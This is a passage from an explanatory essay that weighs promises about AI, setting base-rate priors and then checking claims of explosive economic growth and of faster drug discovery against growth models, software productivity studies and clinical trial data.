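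The Forecasting Research Institute made a more systematic comparison using a tournament it held in 2022. AI specialists and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments) predicted results on four AI benchmarks. In its 2025 review, the institute found that the superforecasters had given an average probability of about 10% to the results that occurred, and the specialists about 25%. The superforecasters gave AI about a 2% chance of reaching a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave it about 9%. AI systems reached that score in July 2025.

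These failures justify raising the probability that AI will become very capable, but a promised benefit also depends on later steps, such as how fast hospitals or builders adopt the technology, which none of the four benchmarks measured. In the earlier example about cheap necessities, raising the probability of the first stage from 60% to 90% raises the probability of the whole promise only from about 7% to about 11%.

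Collections of failed denials have the same defect as collections of successful prophecies. People remember Rutherford because he was wrong, and have mostly forgotten the engineers who correctly doubted that families would soon be driving atomic cars.

### Whether we live at an exceptional time

Freddie deBoer, in *The Temporal Copernican Principle*, argued in 2024 that history gives a very low prior for any claim of radical transformation in our lifetimes. The name alludes to a principle in cosmology that people on Earth do not observe the universe from a privileged place. He argues roughly as follows:

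1. Modern humans have existed for about 250,000 years. With another 50,000, the human story lasts 300,000 years.
2. A long human life lasts about 100 years, or 0.033% of that. (DeBoer wrote ".33%", a slip.)
3. Without special evidence, we should assume that our own century is no more likely than any other to be the most important.
4. The chance that a given lifetime overlaps with the most important period is therefore about one in 3,000.
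5. People who say that AI will soon remake civilisation are claiming to live in such a period.
6. Human psychology inclines us all to overrate the importance of our own time, so the feeling that we live in one is poor evidence.

DeBoer concludes that the claim needs extraordinary evidence, though he allows it could be true. He also anticipates the obvious reply that recent growth makes our time special. He thinks the great period of growth slowed sharply about fifty years ago, and that electricity, sanitation and the germ theory of disease mattered far more than the iPhone.

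Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism* that the third premise fails a simple check. Humanity probably came closest to destroying itself in 1983, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a warning of American missiles to be false. That happened during deBoer's lifetime, and deBoer's method would have put the chance of that below one in a thousand. New weapons were more likely to appear in the twentieth century than in a random century of the Stone Age.

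Alexander instead asks how each type of event is spread through history. Asteroid strikes are spread evenly over time, so 0.03% is correct for them. Great playwrights are spread over people, and about 7% of all the humans who have ever lived are alive now. Inventions are spread over economic and technical progress. World output rose from about $40 trillion to $120 trillion a year during deBoer's life, which is two-thirds of the absolute increase in all of history. But a tenfold rise in early crop yields matters more than a 1% rise in modern yields, even if the modern rise adds more bushels. Alexander therefore prefers to count proportional growth, about 20% of which happened during deBoer's life.

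To answer deBoer's point about the slowdown, he repeats the calculation with total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. That gives about 15%, which he estimated by eye from a paper. He takes this as the chance that the greatest single advance so far falls within deBoer's lifetime. He then doubles it to about 30% for another change as large as a "singularity" in the economist Robin Hanson's sense, because there have been two so far, farming and industry.

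Alexander is right about the third premise. A commenter on deBoer's post made the same objection, arguing that the average rate of plane crashes does not reassure a passenger who has just seen a wing come off. The fifth premise is also too strong for many promises. A cure for Alzheimer's disease would be a great benefit, but it could arrive in a decade that future historians find unremarkable.

The 30% figure is much less secure than the criticism that led to it. Two past revolutions are too few to establish a rate. If revolutions occur at random as technical progress accumulates, a standard 95% confidence interval based on two events puts the chance per lifetime anywhere between 4% and 66%. The figure also covers a lifetime, while many promises about AI cover a decade. A 30% chance comes to about 4% per decade if spread evenly over 80 years, or about 8% if spread over the forty-odd years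 that deBoer had lived when Alexander made his estimate. A revolution also may not benefit the people who live through it. Skeletons suggest that many early farmers were shorter and less healthy than the foragers who preceded them.

In *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020), the philosopher William MacAskill gives a more careful version of deBoer's worry. He considers the claim that we are among the million most influential people who will ever live. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, the prior probability of that claim is one in 100 million, and raising it to one in ten would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 10 million. Promises of cures or growth are far less extreme, so this prior doesn't apply to them.

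MacAskill's distinction between unlikely and "fishy" claims does apply here. A random-looking order of cards, like a printed lottery result, is easy to believe despite its tiny prior. If a supposedly shuffled pack is in perfect order, we suspect that nobody shuffled it, because that is a plausible alternative explanation. The belief that one's own generation is exceptional also has a plausible alternative explanation, since people would often hold it even if it were false. DeBoer's sixth premise is therefore his best one, but it affects the likelihood ratio, by making people's convictions weaker evidence, and doesn't justify a starting probability of one in 3,000.

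### A range for the prior

The reference classes suggest roughly these starting probabilities for the claim that AI will bring an extravagant benefit by 2036. The first and third follow from the calculations for Kurzweil and for Alexander's revolutions, and the other two are judgements.

| Reference class | Chance within ten years | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bold predictions by futurists | About 3% | The grading is harsh, and few futurists knew their subjects well |
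| General-purpose technologies | 1–5% | The class contains only successes, and AI may spread faster |
| Revolutions like farming and industry | 4–8% | There are only two past cases |
| Forecasts of AI progress | About 10% | The errors concern what AI can do, rather than benefits |

A prior between 1% and 10% is defensible, and 5% is a reasonable starting point. Promises that need only ordinary growth over a long time, as Keynes's did, warrant a much higher prior, perhaps the 30–50% success rate of Karnofsky's writers. A set of promises such as the fifteen goals of *Solve Everything*, all due by 2035, warrants much less than 1%, because every one has to succeed. Someone who starts well above 10% is probably already counting AI's recent progress, which is fine as long as they don't count it again as new evidence.

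Alexander describes priors as "easy-come, easy-go". He says the prior probability of being born in Los Angeles is about 0.05%, but seeing the Hollywood sign from the maternity ward should be enough to convince you. Evidence about the future is seldom so decisive. MacAskill estimates that a randomised trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance has a likelihood ratio of about 3. Two independent findings of that strength would raise a prior of 10% to even odds, and three would raise a prior of 5% past even odds. A prior of 1% would need five and deBoer's one in 3,000 would need eight, so even a stubborn sceptic should not need decades of results to change their mind.

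The kind of evidence matters more than the amount. Suppose a new benchmark record is 95% likely if the promised benefit is coming and 90% likely if it isn't. Ten such records, even if they were independent, would raise a prior of 5% only to about 8%. Now suppose the promised benefit is a cure, and success in a large clinical trial by the end of 2031 is 80% likely if the promise is true and 10% likely if it is false. That one success would raise the same 5% prior to about 30%. Without a success by then, the probability should fall to about 1%, or about 2% if the ten benchmark records are also counted.

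## Checking the promise of explosive economic growth

A reader can test a promise about economic growth by redoing the calculation behind it. Growth models combine a few quantities, such as how much work AI can do and how much it saves. Replacing a doubtful estimate of one quantity with a better estimate shows how much the promise depends on that quantity.

A check on these claims starts with the growth that rich countries already achieve. The Stanford economist Charles Jones writes in *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026) that US growth has been stable at roughly 2% a year for 150 years. Electricity, cars, computers and the internet all spread during that period, and none changed the rate much for long. The table starts from an output of $90,000 per person, roughly the current American level.

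| Yearly growth per person | Time to double | Output per person after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | $110,000 |
| 4% | 18 years | $133,000 |
| 10% | 7 years | $233,000 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | $1.24 million |

Amodei's suggestion of 10–20% a year lies between the last two rows. Economists who write about "explosive" growth usually mean 20–30% a year, about ten times the present rate.

### Tasks multiplied by savings

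Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel prize, made the best-known cautious estimate in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). His rule is that when a technology makes some tasks cheaper, total factor productivity rises by those tasks' share of GDP multiplied by the average saving on them. If legal work were 2% of the economy and became 50% cheaper, productivity would rise by 1%. He applied the rule to AI roughly as follows:

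1. AI could do, or help with, about 20% of the work in the US economy.
2. Within ten years, firms would find it profitable to use AI for about 23% of that work, or 4.6% of all work.
3. AI would save about 27% of the labour costs of that work, the average from experiments with writing and customer support.
4. Labour makes up about 54% of the cost of such work, so its total cost would fall by about 14.5%.

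The gain is 0.046 × 0.145, or about 0.7% over the whole decade. Acemoglu then lowered it to about 0.5%, because the experiments mostly covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn.

Three of the four inputs are out of date. The first is based on a judgment of what AI could do in 2023, before AI agents could work for hours on their own. The second came from a study of computer vision, where each firm had to pay for its own system, whereas anyone can now rent a general-purpose model cheaply. The third came from experiments on people using early chatbots. Only labour's share of costs has stayed about the same. The other two columns below use larger, invented inputs.

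| | Acemoglu | Larger inputs | Very large inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work that AI could do or help with | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Part of it where firms use AI within ten years | 23% | 50% | 80% |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 50% | 80% |
| Labour's share of costs | 54% | 54% | 54% |
| Rise in productivity over ten years | 0.7% | 7% | 38% |
| Extra growth per year | 0.07 points | 0.7 points | 3.3 points |

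(Simple multiplication gives 28% in the last column, but it is accurate only for small changes. If costs fall by 28%, the same resources produce 1/0.72 times as much, which is 38% more.)

The middle column is close to a published estimate. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, report that the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices and arrived at 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times his figure. Even the last column raises total growth to only a little over 5% a year. For growth to average 10% a year for a decade, productivity would have to end up 2.1 times as high as at 2% growth, so the cost of producing everything would have to fall by 53%. Labour is only about 54% of costs, so if the whole gain came from saving labour, AI would have to eliminate almost all paid work within ten years.

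Acemoglu's method therefore can't produce explosive growth with any plausible inputs, partly because it measures a one-off saving on existing tasks and treats the supply of workers and the pace of invention as fixed. The case for explosive growth is that AI would change both. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that he dismissed AI's effect on research in a single sentence, even though wider use of computing in research could by itself double the growth rate of productivity.

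### When output can buy workers

Adding machines to an ordinary economy brings smaller and smaller gains, because there are only so many people to use them. A machinist's second lathe adds less than the first. If AI and robots could replace workers completely, this limit would disappear, since money could buy the workers as well as the lathes. Output would pay for more chips, robots and power stations, and these would produce more output. In the simplest version:

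growth = share of output invested × yearly output per dollar of machines − share of machines that wear out each year

Suppose $100 of machines produces $50 of output a year, people invest 40% of output, and a tenth of the machines wear out each year. The economy adds $20 of machines and loses $10, so it grows by 10% a year. If $100 of machines produced $100 a year, growth would be 30%. Neither case requires new inventions once the AI workers exist.

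The same equation describes the current economy, using figures from Jones and Tonetti. Each $100 of capital produces about $40 a year, people invest 20% of output, and 5% of capital wears out each year. The economy therefore grows by 3%, with 2% coming from growth in output per person and 1% from population growth. With machines no more productive than today's, 10% growth would require people to invest 37.5% of output. That is nearly twice the present share, but China has invested an even larger share for years. The least certain assumption is that machines can do everything, including digging the mines and building the chip factories. Growth also depends on how fast the machines wear out. If most of the capital were chips that last four years, a quarter of it would wear out every year. Even if people invested 40% of output, $100 of machines would then have to produce $87.50 a year to give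 10% growth.

In their review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth even if research were not automated. Automating research would speed up this change but might not be enough to cause it.

Research can also make growth accelerate. Any number of machines can use the same idea at once, so an economy that doubles its machines, including its AI researchers, may more than double its output. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) treats these increasing returns to scale as one of three drivers of explosive growth, along with the fast expansion of the AI workforce and a burst of output as AI takes over many tasks in a short time. Increasing returns can be written as Y = AK^β, where Y is output, A is a constant, K is the stock of machines and β is greater than 1. If β is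 1.2, doubling the machines multiplies output by 2.3 and shortens the next doubling time by 13%. If the first doubling takes seven years, the second takes 6.1 and the third 5.3, and infinitely many doublings would take only 54 years in total. Economists call the end point, where output becomes infinite, a singularity. Nobody expects infinite output, but the equation describes growth that keeps speeding up until something outside the equation, such as an energy shortage, stops it.

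Whether returns increase depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes how this slows growth while machines that improve themselves speed it up. The study behind that column, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), adds a second accelerating effect, since higher output also funds more research. In the study's simulation, AI fully automates software research and 5% of research in other fields, and a singularity follows within six years.

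The result depends on assuming that more researchers means faster research. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that standard models assume each doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there are already. But extra researchers help only if the work can be divided and the results usefully combined. If one month of a twelve-month project is an experiment that nobody can shorten, even unlimited researchers could finish the project at most twelve times faster. The paper still concludes that automating research will probably produce an explosion, but on weaker evidence than is usually claimed. Benjamin Jones (2025), an economist at Northwestern University, likewise treats the speed-up in any field as depending on the strength of its bottlenecks, as well as on how many research tasks AI does and how well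 it does them.

Erdil and Besiroglu examined nine objections to predictions of explosive growth from AI and found none decisive. They concluded that such growth is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but that high confidence is unwarranted because of uncertainty about regulation, land, energy, the pace of automation and the value of superhuman ability.

### Weak links

Suppose a town has 100 builders who complete 100 houses a year, with ten people in each of ten jobs. AI then takes over nine of the jobs at no cost, leaving only the wiring. With only its original ten electricians, the town still completes 100 houses a year, although AI now does 90% of the work. If ten of the other builders learn wiring, the town completes 200, and if all ninety do, it completes 1,000.

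Charles Jones calls the remaining jobs weak links. As he observes in his essay, a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive. Jones and Tonetti calculate how much output would rise if AI did some set of tasks infinitely well:

new output ÷ old output = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Here s is the share of GDP now spent on those tasks. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At 0 it can't, and above 1 no task is essential. Software is about 2% of GDP, so with σ at 0.5, infinitely good software would make the economy about 2% richer. For all the work that people do at a computer, the paper uses a share of a third of GDP and its preferred σ of 0.3. Output would then rise by a factor of 1.5^0.43, a gain of only about 19%.

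The 18% figure assumes that the output of all other tasks stays the same, as in the town where nobody retrains. If the displaced workers and equipment moved to the remaining tasks and were just as productive there, the exponent would become 1/(1 − σ) and the gain would be about 79%. Spread over ten years, that would add about 6 percentage points a year to growth, compared with 1.7 points for the smaller gain. Programmers can't become nurses in a month, but many could within a decade, so 18% is too low for a ten-year forecast. Even then, total growth would be about 8% a year, and only until the gain ran out.

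Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which workers do move and automation speeds up research. If AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, growth rises only to about 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are just 13% higher than without the acceleration. If machines across the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes then become infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

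We can use these simulations to test a version of "abundance" from earlier, that US GDP will double between 2030 and 2037. In the fast simulation, output per person would rise by about 65% over those seven years, and population growth of 1% a year would bring the increase in GDP to about 75%. For GDP to double, the whole economy would therefore have to progress faster than the computer industry has.

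The simulations depend on an uncertain estimate of past automation. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT how much work machines had taken over since 1950, and they call this measurement "heroic". They estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If automation went half as fast as ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 points. The paper is also an unfinished draft. Its March 2026 version has growth of 9.6% in 2040 in the fast simulation, but Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) quotes 13%.

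Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, because he thinks automation will come earlier than Jones and Tonetti are willing to imagine. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) also attributes the gap between economists and AI optimists largely to how seriously they take weak links. The two groups disagree less than their forecasts suggest. Jones accepts that growth would accelerate once AI had removed the vast majority of weak links, and Davidson and his co-authors find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. They disagree about how soon AI will be able to do the last few essential tasks.

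### How much of a gain reaches the user

Software is the best place to look for weak links, because programmers adopted AI early and their tools record each stage of the work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

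| Stage | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code written | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 times |

Most of the gain disappears before it reaches users. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort at the next stage, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti assume for the whole economy. In four app marketplaces, they found more new apps but no increase in total use during the apps' first three months. Either the extra apps are poor or people need time to find them, and we can't tell which from the data.

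Their figures also help to update Acemoglu's third input, the saving in labour costs. If developers work the same hours and make 2.8 times as many commits, the labour cost of each commit falls by 64%, far more than the 27% he assumed. But 1.3 times as many releases means that the labour cost of a release falls by only 23%. His number is therefore out of date for writing code but still about right for finished software. (Releases vary in size, so 23% may understate the gain if each one now contains more.)

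*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied one software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they began using AI and kept rising with practice, but the company came close to doubling its output per engineer only in the tenth month. After allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month, the estimated gain was about 1.5 times. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of that gain.

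The company's weak link was code review. Each reviewer had to handle about twice as many pull requests, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. Automated review soon covered more of the code than human review did, yet the share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed flat. AI thus removed a weak link it had created, which is some evidence that weak links need not be permanent. However, careless approval can cause faults that appear only years later, and the gain barely appeared in the company's older code. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools, so He and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound rather than an industry average. Developers in both studies chose when to adopt AI, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

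Averages across all programmers are much lower. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), published in Science, estimated that AI was writing 29% of new Python functions in the United States but had raised code output by only 3.6%. Outside software, the measurable effect is even smaller. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives by Ivan Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. That is nearly 0.5 percentage points a year, about seven times Acemoglu's estimate but a small fraction of what explosive growth would need.

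### Whether AI research feeds on itself

These studies look backward, and their results would matter less if AI were about to improve much faster. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asked whether AI already helps AI research enough to cause a "self-sustaining acceleration". By this they mean that progress would keep speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing stopped growing. They measured AI's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and multiplied three quantities:

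- The return to research: how fast algorithms improve compared with how fast research effort grows. Both have roughly tripled each year, so this is about 1.
- The research boost: how much one extra index point of ability adds to research effort. Nobody has measured this directly.
- The response of ability: how many index points better algorithms add. This is about 6.5 points each time algorithms become 2.7 times as efficient.

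The acceleration sustains itself if the product exceeds 1. The research boost must therefore exceed 1/6.5, which is about 15% per index point.

One rough estimate of the actual boost compares two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's staff have since reported that a recent model makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well short of 15%, which would have required a more than ninefold gain.

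The estimate of 9% is probably too high, because people tend to overrate how much AI helps them. Technical workers in a separate survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and even a doubling comes to only about 4% per point. But the 15% threshold could also be too high. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, and they cite another estimate of ten times. With that figure and everything else unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the 9% boost would be enough. They also think the boost is growing as models improve. Their finding that AI progress doesn't yet sustain its own acceleration is therefore the best reading of weak data, and it could soon change. Two of them work at METR, an AI evaluation group, and write in its note *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026) that they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

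Such an acceleration might still do little for economic growth. The loop requires AI to get better at improving algorithms, a task in which a computer can quickly check the results, but not at nursing or plumbing. Cunningham and colleagues consider an acceleration in these narrow abilities more likely in the near term than a broad one. A narrow acceleration could bring breakthroughs in mathematics and computational chemistry while progress in messier fields stays slow.

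### Observations that would favour each model

The three approaches predict different things well before anyone could see whether GDP had doubled.

| Model | What it leads us to expect by about 2030 | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's calculation | Extra productivity growth too small to notice, with most firms using AI for a few tasks | Several years of productivity growth a full point above trend, led by the industries that use AI most |
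| Weak links | Steep price falls for what AI does, a shrinking share of spending on it, and higher pay for the work that remains | Finished products increasing as fast as the early stages of work, with few people involved at any stage |
| Explosive growth | A rising share of GDP going into chips, robots and power, and machines that build more machines with little human labour | Investment falling because returns disappoint, or AI research still slowed by experiments and human judgement |

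Software already provides one such test. Suppose a reader assigns the 5% prior suggested earlier for extravagant claims to the claim that US GDP will double between 2030 and 2037. The test is whether releases per developer will have risen as much as commits by the end of 2028. If this is 60% likely when the claim is true and 20% likely when it is false, the likelihood ratio is 3, and observing it would raise the probability of the claim to about 14%.

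Growth itself would be much stronger evidence. Suppose output per person has a 50% chance of growing by more than 5% in both 2029 and 2030 if the claim is true, and a 1% chance if it is false. The likelihood ratio is then 50, so seeing that growth would raise the same 5% prior to about 72%. The reader should first check that the economy isn't just recovering from a slump. American GDP grew by about 6% in 2021, when businesses were reopening after the pandemic.

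## Checking the promise to cure most diseases

Amodei predicts that AI will fit 50 to 100 years of medical progress into 5 to 10 years, but a discovery can't cure anyone until people turn it into a treatment, test it and deliver it to patients. Nearly every new drug goes through these steps, so a reader can ask how much extra intelligence would help with each one.

### Why Amodei expects ten times the speed

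Amodei, who worked in biology and neuroscience before he moved to AI, thinks five things would hold back even a system much smarter than any person:

- The outside world runs at its own speed. Cells grow no faster for a clever experimenter, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have many theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
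- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict well.
- People impose limits, such as laws on clinical trials, and are slow to change their habits.
- Nobody can break the laws of physics.

He expects all but the last to loosen with time, since AI might, for example, invent a laboratory test that replaces months of work on animals. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, objects that he still gives the limits too much weight, because nobody can be confident that there is no way round most of them. That is a fair reply to anyone who calls the limits permanent, but Amodei's promise has a deadline, so someone would have to find ways round them before then.

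Amodei bases his tenfold figure on how he thinks biology advances. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a tool such as genome sequencing, accounts for more than half of all progress. The same few people make many of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could also have been made earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. And since most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, millions of AI researchers could pursue many at once. He stops at tenfold because some experiments must still run in sequence, and he is very sceptical that a century's progress could happen in a single year.

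The history of CRISPR supports only half of this argument. A cleverer biologist might well have seen its use in 1990. But regulators didn't approve the first treatment based on it until 2023, eleven years after researchers turned it into an editing tool. If AI makes ten such discoveries a year for a decade, the average one will have only five years to become a treatment before the decade ends.

Better tools haven't made drug development cheaper so far, either. *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*, a review of new testing methods, reports that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, has fallen about 80-fold over six decades. Genome sequencing became thousands of times cheaper during the same period. The number of drugs fell partly because a new drug has to improve on the good ones already on sale,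 and drugs developed with AI will have to do so too.

### From target to patient

Researchers first choose a target, usually a protein that helps cause the disease, and look for a molecule that acts on it. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop* puts the usual time for these two steps at 3–5 years. Tests on cells and animals follow, then three phases of trials in people. The figures for those phases come from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), as reported in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*.

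| Phase | People | Question | Time | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20–100 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | Several months | 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Does it seem to work? | Several months to 2 years | 33% |
| 3 | 300–3,000 | Does it beat the alternative? | 1–4 years | 25–30% |

Multiplying the shares shows that a drug entering phase 1 has a 6% or 7% chance of success. Other estimates differ, partly because they count different drugs. The review of testing methods gives a chance of about 10% and a total development time of 10 to 15 years. For cancer drugs, *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites a chance below 5% and an average of 10.8 years for the three phases.

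Many treatments that pass animal tests fail in people. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* examined 1,257 studies of treatments for acute injuries in small rodents and found that 20% led to human trials. The reviewers could classify what later happened to 83 drugs from those studies. Only three were new drugs that regulators approved for the injury in question, and another four won approval with caveats.

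After the trials, a regulator reviews the evidence, and then somebody has to pay for the drug and get it to the sick. Amodei argues that this last step goes unusually well in medicine, because doctors generally use drugs that work. That is mostly true in rich countries. But drugs that cure hepatitis C went on sale in 2013–14, and in 2022 about 50 million people worldwide still had the disease.

### Faster drugs and more drugs

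Suppose a drug takes 12 years to develop, with 4 years of work before human trials and 8 years for the trials and review. If AI reduced the first 4 years to zero, each drug would still take 8 years, so development would be only 1.5 times as fast.

The best-known real case falls short even of that. Insilico Medicine used AI to find both the target and the molecule for rentosertib, a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, the company's account of the work, reports that going from target to drug candidate took roughly 18 months. This usually takes 3–5 years, so the saving is 1.5 to 3.5 years, which would make a 12-year path 1.1 to 1.4 times as fast. Such timelines can also overstate AI's speed. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* notes that critics of an earlier AI project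 faulted its widely quoted timeline for leaving out the time spent developing the model.

But the number of drugs approved each year can rise even if each drug takes as long as before. Suppose 100 candidates enter trials each year and 10 eventually win approval. If AI triples the number of candidates to 300, and a better choice of targets doubles the success rate to 20%, approvals will rise from 10 a year to 60.

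The extra drugs still have to complete their trials. If trials take 8 years, approvals stay at 10 a year for the first 8 years, leaving only two years of the decade at the higher rate. The table shows total approvals over ten years, which would be 100 without AI. The last column shows how far yearly approvals would have to rise, once the first AI drugs got through, for the decade to produce a century's worth of drugs (1,000).

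| Time from candidate to approval | Approvals in ten years if the yearly number rises sixfold | Rise needed for a century's worth |
|---|---|---|
| 8 years | 200 | 46-fold |
| 4 years | 400 | 16-fold |
| 1 year | 550 | 11-fold |

Amodei assumes something close to the last row, since he expects total delays of about one year for a drug that works very well. His tenfold forecast is therefore consistent, but it depends on trials becoming much shorter at least as much as on AI becoming clever.

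Testing more candidates also requires more patients, who are scarce for many diseases. Choosing better candidates helps because it yields more drugs per trial. By the FDA's figures, about 23 of every 100 candidates reach phase 3 and 6 or 7 pass it. If all 100 worked, there would be about fifteen times as many drugs but only about four times as many phase 3 trials.

AI has increased the supply of drug candidates. Insilico Medicine's *Insilico's Rentosertib Inhalation Solution Receives IND Clearance* (2026) reports that regulators had cleared 13 of the company's programmes for human trials by April 2026, though the thirteenth is an inhaled form of rentosertib, which was already among the other 12.

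There is less sign that AI picks drugs that work. The cancer review reports that almost 90% of AI-discovered molecules pass phase 1, compared with 40–65% historically, but only about 40% pass phase 2, the same as other drugs. Phase 1 mainly tests safety, and many AI programmes have aimed at well-understood targets, where safety problems are less likely. The sample is also small, as only 75 such molecules had entered trials since 2015, and 67 of those were still in trials in 2023. If nothing else changed, raising the phase 1 pass rate from the FDA's figure of 70% to 90% would increase approvals by 29%, while doubling the phase 2 rate, which AI has not yet done, would double them.

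### AI-designed drugs in late 2026

By October 2026 the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Developers had dropped one early AI candidate in phase 1, and another had failed in phase 2. China had conditionally approved one drug that AI helped to find. These are the most advanced cases:

| Drug and disease | Trials | Results | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
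| Rentosertib, lung scarring | Phase 2a: 71 patients, 12 weeks, three dosing schedules against placebo | Lung capacity rose 98 mL on the top dose and fell 20 mL on placebo | Phase 3 results around October 2029 |
| Zasocitinib, psoriasis | Two phase 3 trials against placebo and an older pill, apremilast | Clear or almost clear skin in 69–71%, against 11–13% on placebo and 30–32% on apremilast | FDA decision in March 2027 |
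| GB-0895, severe asthma | Two phase 3 trials, 786 people planned in each | None yet | Main results in late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Mprosevir, COVID-19 | Finished within 3.5 years of the candidate's discovery | Conditional approval in China | – |

Rentosertib tests the promise most directly, because AI chose both its target and its molecule. Its phase 2a result is encouraging, but the trial was small and lasted only 12 weeks, which is short for a disease that lasts years. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes four equal groups, or about 18 patients in each. Early benefits can disappear, as they did with another drug for scarred lungs. *Pamufetinib (TAS-115) for chronic fibrosing interstitial lung diseases with a progressive phenotype* reports that the higher dose held back the loss of lung capacity until week 10, but by week 26 those patients had lost about 158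 mL, against 64 mL in the control group.

The phase 3 trial of rentosertib should settle the matter. It began in September 2026 and will compare the drug with placebo for 52 weeks in 320 patients, without patients or doctors knowing who gets which. The trial is modest in size compared with a recent phase 3 trial of nerandomilast in the same disease, described in *Effect of Nerandomilast in US Patients with Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*, which had 1,177 patients. The main measure, as Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* explains, is how fast patients lose lung capacity over a year, so rentosertib could fully succeed in this trial by slowing that loss, without curing anyone.

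Zasocitinib has much stronger results. Takeda's *Zasocitinib Delivered Superior Efficacy Versus Deucravacitinib in New Phase 3 Head-to-Head Results* (2026) reports a further trial of 604 patients, in which 36.5% of those on zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 13.9% of those on a rival pill that blocks the same protein. In the two earlier trials, Takeda (2026) recorded serious adverse events in 3.0% of patients on zasocitinib and under 1% of those on placebo.

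How much credit AI deserves for zasocitinib is less clear. BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* uses the label in its headline. But Nimbus, the company that discovered the drug, combined machine learning with physics-based simulation against a known target, and its own head of research rejects the phrase "first AI-approved drug". Competing pills also do about as well. Fierce Biotech's *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data* (2026) gives the share of patients whose skin improved by at least 90%. It was 52–61% on zasocitinib after 16 weeks, up to 55% on Johnson & Johnson's Icotyde, and about 65% after 24 weeks on a pill from the company Alumis. (Comparisons between separate trials are only rough.)

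AI played an even smaller part in developing Mprosevir. Global Times' *China’s first AI-assisted innovative drug approved for marketing* reports that another screening method first reduced 49 billion compounds to just over 100. An AI model then narrowed those to nine within days, and six of the nine were highly active. AI also helped improve the chosen molecule. The pace was impressive, but COVID-19 is a favourable case because patients are easy to find and usually recover within weeks.

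### Whether trials can be much shorter

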